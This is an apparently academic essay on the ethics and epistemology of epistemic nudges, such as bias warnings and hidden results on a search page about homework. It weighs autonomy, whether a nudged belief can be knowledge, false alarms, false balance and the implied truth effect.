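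Piedrahita and Vermaire take a position between the two. They argue that what our peers do can be evidence, and so can the ease with which examples come to mind. But reasons are so easy to find that you even have one to eat your car, if you need iron in your diet. The test is whether people respond to a reason in proportion to its strength, and the effects of defaults suggest that they often don't. If a default worked only as a recommendation, it should do no better than an explicit one. But registering people as organ donors unless they opt out has raised enrolment more than official appeals have.

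Their objection to the bolder claim is convincing, but a large effect isn't always a sign of poor reasoning. Suppose the woman means to read three of the twelve results and has no idea which are best. If one takes an extra click, she has a tiny reason to skip it, and a tiny reason is enough when nothing weighs against it. Everyone in her position might skip that result without reasoning badly. To judge whether people overreacted, we need to know how evenly balanced their choice was. The example also shows how a designer could steer people without interfering with their reasoning.

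### Deceit without bypassing

Keeling (2017), in *Autonomy, Nudging and Post-Truth Politics*, argues that Levy hasn't shown that nudges to reason respect autonomy. For Keeling, bypassing someone's reasoning matters only as evidence of a kind of deceit that is incompatible with respect for people who can reason. Suppose you must choose between A and B, and only two pieces of evidence matter. Given either piece alone, you should choose A, but given both, you should choose B. Someone who withholds one piece will get you to choose A, and will have deceived you even though your reasoning is faultless.

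The example shows that leaving someone's reasoning intact is not enough to respect her autonomy, but it doesn't show that nudges to reason are deceitful. To support that charge, Keeling imagines a law that makes a newspaper print some arguments for a political position it opposes. He thinks the law fails to respect the paper's readers, because we ought to treat them as people who have weighed the reasons for and against reading it. Many of them haven't, but Keeling holds that they deserve this treatment because they are capable of weighing those reasons. His example resembles a tool that suggests articles from the other side.

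Levy replies that the law involves no deception unless the government keeps it secret, and defenders of nudges needn't support secrecy. Readers can ignore the extra articles, and making information available doesn't coerce anyone. If it is wrong to expose people to information they don't want, exposing them to arguments they don't want raises the same problem.

Levy is more persuasive, at least about suggested articles. If we had to treat everyone as though they had already weighed all the evidence, we couldn't even ask a colleague whether she had seen a study that contradicts her view. But Keeling's complaint is stronger against comments on someone's reasoning. Telling the woman that she is favouring her own side presumes much more about her than offering her an article in favour of homework. A friend who told her this would probably have heard her argue. A tool should claim no more about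 her than it has evidence for. The homework label mostly meets this standard, because it describes the article and warns only that reading it may reinforce her opinion.

### Good reasoning for someone else's benefit

Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, gives a more detailed account of how a nudge works. People tend to decide by heuristics, simple rules that take only a few considerations into account, such as taking the first option that is good enough. A cafeteria layout that leads diners past the apples before the cake is a nudge because it allows them to use this rule. Parmer distinguishes the nudge from the action that may follow. When a diner finds the apples good enough, they trigger her disposition to follow the rule. If she then takes one, she performs a nudged action, but she might still walk on because she wants to see everything first.

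Information alone doesn't usually count as a nudge on this account, because it doesn't prompt people to use any particular rule. Parmer finds a smiling or frowning face on an energy bill harder to classify. It tells people how their consumption compares with the local average, but it may also work by making them feel proud or ashamed. A warning symbol next to a search result raises the same difficulty.

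Parmer focuses on self-guidance, the part of autonomy that consists in acting on one's own view of what one has reason to do. Self-guidance requires reasoning well, which takes good rules and some flexibility in applying them. For example, believing experts is generally a good rule, but a good reasoner will make an exception for an expert who denies that smoking causes lung cancer if she thinks a tobacco company pays him. Using a shortcut can therefore be good reasoning, especially since nobody has the time or memory to consider everything.

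This leads to three design specifications. First, the nudge should invite people to use a rule that is good in that situation. Second, applying the rule should involve their own view of their reasons, as when a diner judges whether an apple is good enough. Third, people should be able to stop following the rule if they think they have a better reason to do something else, or that the rule's reason doesn't count in this case.

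Parmer knew of no study that had directly tested whether people can stop themselves. *Nudgeability*, a review by de Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel (2021), found that nudges can't push people into something they don't want, and that their effects don't depend on transparency or on how people are thinking at the time. The second finding is somewhat encouraging, because if nudges also work on people who are deliberating, they don't have to catch people when they aren't. But it doesn't show that nudges work through deliberation. The finding about preferences is less reassuring for a search page. Someone who dislikes apples will resist a cafeteria layout that promotes them, but few people have a firm preference about which three of twelve unfamiliar articles to read.

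Even a nudge that meets all three specifications can be manipulative. Parmer describes a grocer who puts his most profitable snacks by the entrance and better ones, at about the same price, by the tills. Customers take the first snack that seems good enough. They follow a sensible rule, apply their own standards and could walk on if they saw a reason to. The grocer relies on all of this to sell them the worse snack. His tactic depends on customers reasoning well, so teaching them to reason better might not protect them.

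A search company could do something similar with bias warnings. Suppose it puts accurate labels on articles that agree with the reader, but leaves them off sites that carry its own advertisements. Each label gives her a reason to look elsewhere. She responds sensibly, and the company gets more visits to the sites that earn it money. An auditor who checked the labels one at a time would find nothing wrong, and would have to look at which articles had none.

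### Whose goals, and whose reasons?

To rule out such cases, we need conditions on a nudge's goals as well as on the reasoning it uses. Mills (2015) proposes four in *The Heteronomy of Choice Architecture*. Heteronomy, the opposite of autonomy, here means acting from a motive that overrides or subverts one's own will. According to Mills, a nudge avoids heteronomy if it serves goals the person really holds, is easy to avoid, has a justification the designer could give in public, and is transparent. Transparency means that people know what kinds of nudges an institution uses and where they will encounter them.

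Critics doubt that a nudge can meet these conditions and still work. One objection is that if a nudge is effective, people won't use the opt-out, so the opt-out is worth very little. Mills answers that a nudge can be effective and still leave people a useful opt-out, unless it pushes them away from what they want. A reminder to compare a decision with one's usual choices can be effective because it helps the person deciding. The review by de Ridder and colleagues supports Mills on transparency, since it suggests that a nudge needn't be secret to work.

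A more serious difficulty is that designers often don't know what people want. If the woman wants to find out whether homework works, a warning about one-sided reading helps her. If she is preparing to speak against homework in a debate, she needs the best arguments on that side, and the warning distracts her. Mills suggests questions that get people to compare a decision with what they care about most. A search tool could ask her whether she wants an overview or the case for one side.

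*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) also centers on whether an influence fits a person's goals, though it concerns social media feeds rather than bias warnings. For Graff, autonomy requires that people can act for good reasons and that those reasons fit their own commitments and plans. In his example, Alice spends an evening looking at photos of her friends at parties, grows dissatisfied with her own life, then sees an advertisement and buys tickets for a band she only vaguely likes. If she had decided to spend her free evenings learning French, that decision would have given her more reason to study. One concert hardly matters, but if her feed keeps drawing her away, she has less say in how she spends her evenings.

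Nobody at the company needs to have intended this, because the algorithm has learned which posts lead people like Alice to click on such advertisements. Graff therefore argues that online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably risks undermining people's autonomy and whoever exerts it could refrain. He compares this with a housing company whose negligence makes a building collapse on its tenants, and which is to blame whatever it intended.

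By this standard, a designer's good intentions aren't enough to justify a bias warning. Suppose the woman wants to know how much homework suits a seven-year-old. A tool that keeps prompting her to read the other side will draw her back to whether homework is good or bad in general. Each prompt may give her a reason, but not one relevant to her question. If constant prompts made her intellectually lazy, as Meehan fears, that would count against them too.

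Graff doesn't say exactly how much risk is too much, and autonomy comes in degrees. A fair comparison would be between the warning and what the user would see without it. If a platform already ranks articles by how long they keep people scrolling, an occasional warning may make the user more responsive to reasons.

### The label and the hidden result

The homework experiment combined two influences that need separate verdicts. The table applies Mills's conditions to them.

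| Condition | Label on a visible result | Result hidden behind a labelled button |
|---|---|---|
| Serves her own goals | Yes, if she wants a well-founded opinion | Perhaps, but she can't tell whether the hidden article would serve them better |
| Easy to avoid | Yes, she can ignore it | Mostly, at one click per result |
| Publicly justifiable | Yes, if the site explains its purpose | Harder, because the site must also justify the extra effort |
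| Transparent | Yes | Partly, since she can see that something is hidden but not what it is |

The label's wording gives the woman a reason to read something else as well. It gives her no reason to think that homework works, so it shouldn't by itself change her mind about that. The reason to read more is stronger for someone who has read only one side than for a teacher who has read every trial. She can weigh the advice to choose another article by asking who is giving it and why, and she can follow the link to read about confirmation bias. If the wording, the advice or the linked information persuades her, the first premise is false of the label and the autonomy objection fails. If she avoids the article because a bright box makes it look defective, the premise is true of the box, and the designer should use a plainer one.

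Hiding a result is different because requiring an extra click gives her no information about the article. She also can't see the title, which she needs to judge whether the article is worth a click. She can still open everything, but she can't form a reason to open that article in particular, so the design does badly on Parmer's third specification. The page may also mislead her. Six of the eight visible results disagree with her, so at a glance the debate looks three to one against her, although the full page is evenly split. This comes close to the deceit that worries Keeling, though the buttons show her that something is missing.

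Mills would be more lenient, because he thinks that making people work a little harder for information is unlikely to constrain them significantly, whereas withholding it would be deceptive. He is right that one click barely limits her freedom to read the article. But a small obstacle can have a large influence, and in the experiments hiding alone could account for nearly all of the drop in clicks on confirming results. Most of that drop may therefore have come from the part of the design that is harder to reconcile with her autonomy.

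The verdict would change if she had asked the tool to put articles she was likely to agree with behind a button, because the extra click would then be her own safeguard against a habit she wanted to break. Without her consent, the designer could leave every title visible and put the same button in front of all twelve articles. She would then have a moment to think before each one, and the extra click wouldn't favour either side.

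## Can a belief reached through a nudge be knowledge, and is it the user's own?

Peter is so afraid of spiders that he always believes there are none around, even when his house is full of webs. A friend clears away the webs and the spiders. Peter's belief is now true, and his evidence supports it, but he still believes it only because he is afraid. Fratantonio uses this case to show that someone can correct a person's beliefs without helping him to think.

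An epistemic nudge could also leave the woman looking up homework with a true belief held for a bad reason. She would not then be governing her belief by reasons she can recognise as her own. She would also struggle to defend it to her relative, or to tell when new evidence should change her mind.

### Fighting one bias with another

Many epistemic nudges work by using a bias, so the beliefs they produce are irrational. Miyazono (2023), in *Epistemic Libertarian Paternalism*, calls this the irrationality problem. His main example is the framing effect, the tendency to judge the same fact differently depending on its wording. In experiments by Altay and Mercier, supporters of vaccination had a more positive attitude after reading that 999 people in 1,000 have no severe side effects than after reading that one in 1,000 does. A health authority could use the first wording to offset groundless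 fears. Suppose Ken reads it and concludes that vaccines are safe. He is right, but the wording influenced him even though both versions give the same risk.

The problem is more serious for beliefs than for choices. A default that gets Ken to save for retirement can leave him better off even if he saves only out of inertia. But a nudge meant to improve his beliefs is harder to defend if it makes them irrational.

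Bias warnings largely avoid the problem, because it arises only for nudges that trigger a bias, not for those that block one or provide information. Miyazono says that a "disputed" tag on a Facebook post changes people's evidence about the post, so they can respond to it rationally. The homework label similarly gives the woman information about an article. The problem is more likely to arise when a tool silently changes the ranking, if she trusts an article more simply because it is at the top.

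Miyazono accepts that nudged beliefs are often irrational, but defends a mild epistemic paternalism that uses nudges and blocks nobody's inquiry. He thinks a nudge is justifiable if it meets two conditions:

1. The person is more likely to form a true belief with the nudge than without it.
2. The person is not more likely to form an irrational belief with the nudge than without it.

A nudge can meet the second condition when some influence of the same kind is unavoidable. The authority has to word the risk somehow, and any wording would probably subject Ken to a framing effect. By contrast, suppose the authority mentions a random low number before asking people how many vaccination accidents there have been. People's estimates move towards numbers they have just seen, so those who overestimate the danger might end up nearer the truth. But nobody needed to mention the number, so this nudge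 makes people's beliefs more accurate but less rational.

One could object that withholding misleading facts is better than nudging, because people can then reason well from what remains. Miyazono replies that withholding facts restricts inquiry and may encourage conspiracy theories, and that the remaining facts still have to be worded in some way.

His second condition is harder to meet if a neutral wording exists, and the authority could print both figures side by side. Miyazono suspects that this wouldn't remove the framing effect, since Ken would still have judged differently under a different wording. But that shows only that Ken is susceptible to framing, not that framing distorted this belief. Miyazono leaves the question open, along with whether any real nudge meets his conditions.

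The first condition is a problem for tools that steer people towards the other side of a debate. Suppose homework does help, and 50 of 100 users believe this. If a tool gets ten people on each side to switch, 50 are still right. The number who are right rises only if more people switch towards the truth than away from it, for example 15 against 5. That could happen if users respond to the quality of the evidence, but not if they believe whatever is easiest to find.

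Even a nudge that meets both conditions may leave the user thinking as badly as before. Miyazono's defence shows that correcting someone in this way can be acceptable, but not that the correction gives her knowledge.

### Knowledge without good reasoning

Grundmann argues that a belief reached through a nudge can be knowledge. In his example, John, the charismatic leader of a political party, commits a murder, and a court convicts him on overwhelming evidence. His followers refuse to believe it. Alicia, who handles the court's public relations, therefore presents the trial to make John seem unsympathetic and suspicious, and chooses photographs in which he looks ugly. Mia, a party member, now believes he is guilty. She has had good evidence all along, but she changes her mind because she has stopped liking him.

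Grundmann argues that Mia may still know that John is guilty. He relies on the view that knowledge is safe belief. A belief is safe if the method that produced it yields only true beliefs, both in fact and in situations that could easily have arisen. If Mia's method is "believe whatever the presentation makes attractive", her belief isn't safe, because a liar could have used an attractive presentation to mislead her. But if her method is "believe what Alicia steers me towards", her belief may be safe, since Alicia steers people only towards the truth.

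The argument therefore depends on including Alicia in the method. Grundmann supports this with a story about a clock. Russell comes downstairs at exactly 8.15 every morning and reads the time from an old clock. On even dates it works. On odd dates a demon stops it at 8.15 and restarts it later. Russell gets the time right every day, but Grundmann thinks he knows it only on even dates. Russell does the same thing each morning, so the difference must lie in the clock, and his method must include it. (Grundmann admits that not everyone shares this verdict.)

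For a nudge to produce knowledge in this way, the nudger typically has to know the truth, want the person to believe it, and nudge systematically and effectively. The person must also have no undefeated evidence against the belief or the way she formed it. This last requirement makes knowledge from a secret nudge fragile. If Mia found out why Alicia chose the photographs, she would have a reason to distrust her belief, and might lose her knowledge unless she also learned that Alicia was reliable.

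Grundmann's conclusion is conditional. Nudges can produce knowledge if knowledge is safe belief and if methods include the right parts of the environment. A similar argument covers justified belief, if a belief needs only a reliable method to be justified. Evidentialists should reject the argument, because they hold that a justified belief must rest on the believer's evidence, and Mia's doesn't. Virtue theorists should too, because they think knowledge has to come from the believer's own competence. Someone could also accept the safety view but deny that Alicia is part of Mia's method.

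Even if Grundmann is right, his argument is little help to the designer of a page on homework, who doesn't know which side is correct. It applies better to a health authority.

### Clearing the way for reasons

Piedrahita and Vermaire find Grundmann's verdict on Mia counterintuitive. They imagine a juror who believes a defendant is guilty only because the prosecution has played on her racism. The defendant is guilty, the evidence is strong, and these prosecutors make racist appeals only against guilty people. Her belief seems as safe as Mia's, but it would be odd to say she knows the defendant is guilty.

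The philosophers Jonathan Matheson and Valerie Joly Chock suggest two ways an evidentialist could allow knowledge from nudges. One is to say that a belief rests on evidence as long as the person thinks the evidence supports it, whatever caused the belief. Piedrahita and Vermaire answer that racism could also cause the juror to think the evidence supports a conviction.

The other suggestion is that evidence may bring someone most of the way to a belief and a nudge may supply the final push. Piedrahita and Vermaire agree that knowledge can survive some irrational influence. Suppose you tend to blame thieves whenever you lose something. You can still know that someone picked your pocket if you watch it happen on a security video. But the video would have convinced you without that tendency, so the example doesn't show that you can know something you needed an irrational push to believe.

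They propose a different route that doesn't require a relaxed view of knowledge. A nudge can stop someone from knowing something by distracting her from good evidence. A second nudge can remove the distraction, so that she can form a belief from the evidence she already has. Suppose the woman is reading a sound survey of families while a video of a child crying over a worksheet plays beside it. A browser tool pauses the video. If she then draws her conclusion from the survey, she can know it to be true. She was lucky to have the tool, but that doesn't rule out knowledge, just as someone who narrowly escapes a lack of oxygen can still know the answer to a sum she then does correctly.

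Piedrahita and Vermaire call such interventions enabling nudges. This is the best argument that a nudge can lead to knowledge, because evidentialists and virtue theorists can both accept it. It covers fewer nudges than Grundmann's argument, though, since it requires the person to have good reasons and use them. Piedrahita and Vermaire add that even an enabling nudge may be patronising.

### What a nudged choice lacks

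Whether a belief is knowledge and whether it is the user's own are separate questions. A person can reason carefully from misleading evidence and reach a false conclusion that is entirely her own. If Grundmann is right, Mia's belief is knowledge, but she owes it mostly to Alicia. Enoch's theory of autonomy in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* helps to explain what Mia lacks, although it concerns choices rather than beliefs.

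Enoch divides autonomy into two values. Sovereignty is having the final say over what one does. Non-alienation is living in accordance with one's deep commitments. Someone who breaks a diet he cares about has the final say but acts against his commitments. If his son takes the dessert away, he keeps to his diet but loses the final say.

Some nudges seem to threaten neither value. Enoch imagines that he keeps kosher but is sometimes tempted by bacon, and that a cafeteria owner helps him by placing it below eye level. He can still take it, and his commitments require him to leave it alone. But Enoch thinks something is missing. Without the nudge, he would have kept kosher because the choice was his and he made it well, whereas now a good explanation of why he didn't take the bacon has to include where the owner put it.

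Enoch compares this with archery. An archer may be skilful and hit the bullseye, but the shot is a full achievement only if she hits it because of her skill. Many virtue theorists similarly hold that a person has knowledge only if her belief is true, she thought well, and the belief is true because she thought well. On odd dates, Russell's belief is true and reading a clock is a sensible way to form it, but he is right by luck. Each case involves success, something the person contributes, and a connection between the two.

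| | Success | The person's part | How the connection can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archery | The arrow hits the bullseye | Skill | A lucky gust brings it there |
| Knowledge | The belief is true | Good thinking | The clock happens to have stopped at the right time |
| Autonomous choice | The choice fits her commitments | She has the final say | A nudge explains why it fits |
| A belief of one's own (not in Enoch) | The belief fits her own standards of evidence | She can revise it as the evidence changes | A nudge explains why it fits |

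Enoch suggests only tentatively that autonomy may be part of what makes knowledge an achievement. His separate manuscript on belief is titled *Epistemic Autonomy May Not Be a Thing*, so he might well reject the last row. That row replaces commitments with standards of evidence, and the final say with the ability to revise a belief, because people can't simply choose what to believe. On this extension, Mia may accept that one should believe a well-supported verdict, and she can still change her mind. But her belief fits her standards because of Alicia's photographs rather than her own assessment of the evidence.

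One objection is that every choice and belief has countless causes outside the person's control. Enoch answers that the connection depends on what a good explanation would mention, not on everything that played a causal role. His parents' meeting is one cause of his avoiding bacon, but a good explanation of that choice wouldn't mention it. Autonomy therefore depends partly on context, and even on intentions. If the owner had put the bacon in the same place for no particular reason, its position would usually matter less to the explanation, and the choice would be more autonomous. Some readers will find it strange that the owner's motive can affect how far the choice is Enoch's own.

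Autonomy comes in degrees, so a weak nudge reduces it less than one that almost nobody resists. But Enoch holds that any effective nudge reduces autonomy somewhat, even one that people know about or one that counteracts an advertisement. He would presumably say the same of pausing the distracting video. This is compatible with Piedrahita and Vermaire's view, because the tool can make the woman more responsive to reasons than she was while the video played, but less autonomous than if she had ignored the video without help.

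Merely giving someone information is different. If you tell Enoch that a dish contains bacon and he leaves it, your remark helps to explain his choice, but it does so by informing his reasoning. By the same standard, the information in a bias warning needn't reduce the user's autonomy.

None of this makes all nudging wrong. Enoch thinks the loss of autonomy makes a nudge wrong only if the nudger owes it to the person to deal with her on more autonomous terms, and other considerations can outweigh that duty. So whether a search company wrongs its users by nudging them depends partly on how much it owes them.

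### Does she become a better thinker?

A person can know something and still be a poor thinker. Fratantonio describes Jenny, who believes everything she reads in books, even fantasy novels. Her parents remove every book from the house except the history books. Jenny then reads that the Second World War ended in 1945, and plausibly knows it. But she is as gullible as before, and would still believe a fantasy novel if she found one at a library.

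Meehan (2024), in *Epistemic Vices in a Non-Ideal World*, worries that nudges only cover up epistemic vices, like bubble wrap around a vase. These vices are dispositions and ways of thinking that make people bad thinkers, such as gullibility and dogmatism. She thinks dogmatism is a deeper psychological disposition than the habit of reading only one side, so a nudge that changes the habit leaves the dogmatism alone. Her worry depends on this view, because if dogmatism were just the habit, the nudge would reduce it. She also compares thinking to a muscle that wastes away without exercise, so a tool that does people's thinking for them could leave them worse off.

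In reply, Fratantonio cites a study finding that the lasting effects of nudges depend on the kind of behaviour. She also points out that the charge of laziness assumes nudges bypass reflection, but the philosopher Evan Riley, whose account Meehan uses, concedes that some nudges give people new information and get them to reason about it.

A designer could also reply that bubble wrap is useful. It prevents breakages without making the vase any stronger, and a tool that prevents one bad decision has done some good even if its user stays as dogmatic as before. This is a fair defence of an occasional nudge, but it is weaker for a tool that runs during every search, because the user may then have few chances to practise without it. The muscle comparison also suggests that it matters which part of the work the tool does. When it pauses a video, the woman still has to weigh the survey herself, but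 she gets no practice in choosing articles if the tool chooses them for her.

### Two users with the same belief

Suppose homework does improve the results of secondary school pupils, and two users, Ruth and Clare, are both convinced it is useless. Ruth's search page puts the articles that agree with her behind buttons, which she doesn't bother to press. She reads the first three visible articles, all in favour of homework, and is persuaded. Clare's page shows every article but puts a warning on those that agree with her. She realises she was about to read only those, and opens the strongest article on each side. She finds that only the studies in favour of homework compared similar pupils, and changes her mind.

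Ruth and Clare now hold the same true belief. Ruth's may still be rational, because the extra click affected what she read and not necessarily how she judged it. If her three articles report good studies and she weighed them sensibly, an evidentialist could say her belief is justified.

It is less clear that Ruth knows, even on Grundmann's generous view. Alicia steers people towards the truth, whereas Ruth's page steers them away from whatever they already think. If Ruth had started with the right opinion, the page would have hidden the best articles supporting it and she might have abandoned it, so her belief doesn't seem safe. Clare's method is more reliable, because someone who started with the right opinion and compared the studies as she did would probably have kept it.

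On the extension of Enoch's account, Clare's belief is also more her own. She believes that homework helps because of the better studies and her comparison of them, along with the warning that led her to compare them. Any explanation of Ruth's belief would have to mention that the page made one side easier to reach. Clare would have achieved slightly more if she had thought of checking both sides herself, and neither user is sure to check both next time without a tool.

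The designs don't guarantee this difference. Ruth could have pressed the buttons and compared both sides as carefully as Clare did. Clare could have taken the warning to mean that her opinion was wrong, and switched sides without reading anything. She would then have been right about homework for no good reason, much as Peter was about the spiders.

The homework experiments measured clicks and changes of opinion, which can't fully distinguish Ruth from Clare. Researchers could tell them apart by making two versions of each page, one in which the articles for homework report the better studies and one in which the articles against it do. Users who weigh the evidence as Clare did would tend to end up on whichever side had the better studies. Users who believe what is easiest to reach would end up on the visible side in both versions.

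## What if the tool is wrong about who is biased?

The warning helped Clare because she was about to read only one side. The same warning would be a mistake for a teacher who has read every trial on homework and is looking for one she half remembers. A tool that compares people's clicks with a threshold will warn both. How often it makes this mistake depends on both the tool and how common one-sided searching is.

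### How many warnings are false alarms?

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose people make 1,000 searches, and 300 of them are misleadingly one-sided, meaning that what the person skipped would have changed a reasonable reader's view. The tool correctly flags 240 of these (80 per cent), but it also wrongly flags 140 of the other 700 (20 per cent). So 140 of its 380 warnings, or 37 per cent, are false alarms.

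If only 100 of the searches are misleadingly one-sided, the same tool catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 180 of the other 900, so 69 per cent of its warnings are now false alarms.

| Misleading searches per 1,000 | Correct warnings | False alarms | Misleading searches missed | Share of warnings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 140 | 60 | 37% |
| 200 | 160 | 160 | 40 | 50% |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 20 | 69% |

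Nobody knows which row best matches real searches. In the homework experiments, people who saw the normal page made only 53 to 58 per cent of their clicks on results that supported their own side, so seriously misleading searches may be fairly rare, at least when the page is balanced. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more misleading searches. If the tool caught 50 of the 100 misleading searches instead of 80, and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the other searches, 47 per cent of its warnings would still be false alarms.

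False alarms also add up for each user. If the errors are independent, someone who never searches in a misleading way has an 89 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in ten searches (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But the errors probably aren't independent. The teacher reads mostly one side for the same good reason every time, so she might get a false alarm on nearly every search while other people get none.

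### Is it always an error to read mostly one side?

The example assumes that we can tell a misleading search from a harmless one. A tool can't tell them apart by counting clicks, and philosophers disagree about which searches count as misleading.

Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* retells an anecdote by the philosopher C. S. Peirce that illustrates one bad reason for reading only one side. A friend begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper, because its fallacies might change his mind about free trade. The friend argued that Peirce already accepted that free trade was right and surely didn't want to believe something false. By the same reasoning, if homework is useless, any evidence that it works must be misleading, so the woman might as well ignore it.

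This reasoning is mistaken because new evidence can weaken the belief that was supposed to justify ignoring it. Someone who is confident that homework is useless may no longer be entitled to that confidence once she learns of a good study in its favour. Kelly adds that this dogmatism makes beliefs depend on the order in which people happen to encounter evidence. A dogmatist who consulted two equally reliable experts with opposite views would side with whichever she saw first.

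Kelly defends people who examine opposing evidence more harshly than evidence on their own side. He imagines that Socrates offers Cebes an argument for the immortality of the soul. If Cebes rejects it merely because he disbelieves the conclusion, he is being dogmatic. But if his disbelief makes him look harder and he finds a real flaw, the flaw is a good reason to reject the argument, whatever made him look for it. This defence covers a woman who opposes homework and reads articles in favour of it with suspicion, but not one who never opens them.

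Westfall, in *Polarization is Epistemically Innocuous*, extends the defence to selective reading. A student might learn about the causes of crime from professors who study the subject, and never see the counter-arguments on racist forums. Those arguments are poor, but they would lower her confidence if she read them. Her reading is one-sided, yet she knows more than she would if she spent time on the forums. Westfall concludes that selective reading can be reasonable when people have good grounds for trusting some sources over others.

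Selective reading can also be reasonable for someone who already knows the other side's case. If the woman read ten articles in favour of homework last year, an eleventh will probably teach her little. A tool that started tracking her reading this week would have recorded only the three articles against homework that she just opened.

There is even a case for avoiding some articles because one doesn't know enough. *Epistemic Obligations of the Laity* points out that a climate scientist can safely read a misleading article about the climate because she will spot the mistakes, whereas other readers may have reason to stay away. Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, argues that when ordinary people research expert topics they are likely to undermine their own knowledge, and that accepting expert testimony is a far more reliable route to the truth. If so, a prompt to read the other side is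 safest for the people who need it least. (Expertise isn't always a protection, though. Fantl, in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, holds that amateurs are sometimes more immune to misleading arguments than experts are.)

Levy recommends exploratory inquiry, which means reading to understand a question rather than to settle it. A tool could follow this advice by inviting the woman to see what supporters of homework argue, without suggesting that she should decide who is right after three articles.

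The obvious objection to all these defences is that people are bad at judging when they apply. Regular readers of the racist forum also trust their sources and distrust the professors. Westfall accepts that people in a bad bubble can defend their trust in the same way as people in a good one. But he thinks the difference is whether that trust is justified, and he suspects that people who read everything with equal trust would suspend judgement too often.

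This is a good defence of the student, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether she is like the student or like the forum's readers. The bias blind spot gives her a reason to doubt her own judgement. Alsharif and Symons (2020), in *Open-mindedness as a Corrective Virtue*, describe open-mindedness as a disposition to resist the harm that confirmation bias does to reasoning, inquiry and the fair evaluation of evidence. On that account, an open-minded person has to judge fairly what she reads, but she needn't read the same number of articles from each side. A tool might therefore detect bias better by asking a user to state the best argument against her view than by counting her clicks. If she can, she probably doesn't need the warning.

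### False balance

Suppose someone reads five articles explaining that vaccines don't cause autism. All five agree with her, so a tool like the one on the homework page would warn her and suggest an article from the other side. This is false balance, which means presenting two positions as about equally well supported when they are not. If 98 of 100 studies found no link and a page showed six articles for each position, a reader who assumed the page was a fair sample would think the evidence was evenly split.

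On a settled question, a tool that warns users when a source agrees with them is also hardest on the people who are right. Most good sources agree with them, so they get a warning whenever they read one of those sources. Someone who believes that vaccines cause autism can read the same sources without seeing a warning.

Schools face this problem whenever they set a curriculum. Goldman observed that health classes don't give "equal time to drug pushers", and discussed the exclusion of creationism from science lessons as another possible case. Schools have other reasons for both policies, as Jackson notes, but the policies also show that leaving a side out can improve people's understanding.

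A designer could turn the warnings off for settled questions. Someone would then have to decide which questions are settled, and the reason for judging users' searches rather than their conclusions was to avoid such decisions. For heavily researched questions, the tool may do better to suggest a review of all the evidence than an article that disagrees with the user. The review would correct someone who was wrong without misleading someone who was right.

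### What people infer when there is no warning

A tool can also do harm when it misses a bias, because people may take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed that when some false headlines carry a warning, people find the headlines without one more believable.

The inference is partly rational. In the first row of the invented example, 30 per cent of all searches are misleading, but only about 10 per cent of those that get no warning are (60 of 620), so a user who sees no warning is right to be somewhat reassured. Pennycook and colleagues proved a similar result for headlines with a model based on Bayes' rule. A warning should lower people's belief in a headline and the absence of one should raise it, whatever they initially believe about how many headlines fact-checkers examine and how often fact-checkers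 err.

In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw six of the false headlines tagged "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", a label Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines averaged 0.220 among participants who saw no tags. Among those who saw tags, the tagged headlines averaged 0.187 and the untagged false ones 0.229. Both effects were small, but the unwanted increase for untagged false headlines was about a quarter of the size of the intended decrease for tagged ones.

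In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. The warning was more noticeable, with the word "FALSE" stamped in red on three-quarters of the false headlines. A third group also saw "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines. The table shows the percentage of headlines people would consider sharing.

| | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
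|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headlines without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headlines with a stamp | – | – | 46.0% |
| True headlines without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

The "FALSE" stamps lowered sharing of the headlines they marked by 13.7 percentage points and raised sharing of unmarked false headlines by 6.4 points. If these effects held, the warnings would increase the sharing of false news overall whenever fact-checkers stamped fewer than about 32 per cent of false headlines (6.4 ÷ 20.1). Real fact-checkers probably stamp a smaller share than that. But the effects might well differ outside the study, because Pennycook and colleagues had told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75 per cent of the headlines. People who know that most headlines are unchecked have less reason to trust one without a stamp.

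Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the implied truth effect and slightly reversed it. With both stamps in use, people evidently took a missing stamp to mean that nobody had checked the headline. The share of people who thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines fell from 38 to 16 per cent. However, people also became less willing to share true headlines that nobody had checked.

Bias warnings might have a similar effect, although this experiment tested only warnings about falsehood. The woman could take a page without warnings as proof that her reading was balanced, even though the tool had failed to classify the articles. Displaying "not checked" in such cases would remove the ambiguity.

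### Who has the authority to correct people?

Even an accurate tool raises the question of who decides what counts as biased. Riley (2017), in *The Beneficent Nudge Program and Epistemic Injustice*, thinks defenders of nudging ask this about single nudges when they should ask it about whole programmes. Riley accepts that some nudges are permissible and that a nudge can respect autonomy. But a programme that allows many nudges can still cause epistemic injustice, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* defines as a wrong done to someone in her capacity as a knower.

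The best-known form of epistemic injustice is giving someone less credibility than she deserves. Riley adds "reflective incapacitational injustice", which leaves some people with less ability or fewer chances than others to reason critically, including about what their goals should be. Riley concludes that we should oppose any nudging programme until someone shows that it is just.

False alarms could easily cause the first kind of injustice if they affect some people more than others. Suppose that 100 of the 700 sound searches in the example come from parents of disabled children, who mostly read accounts by families like their own, and 600 come from other parents. If the tool wrongly flags 50 per cent of the first group's searches and 15 per cent of the second's, it still produces 140 false alarms, an overall rate of 20 per cent. But parents of disabled children, who may know something about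 homework that other parents don't, would hear far more often that they are biased.

One could object that Riley's demanding burden of proof should apply equally to the ranking people already use, which nobody has shown to be just either. A warning that prompts reflection is also less likely than a silent nudge to weaken people's reasoning. Riley's argument is strongest against a large system of corrections that users can't question, even if each correction looks harmless.

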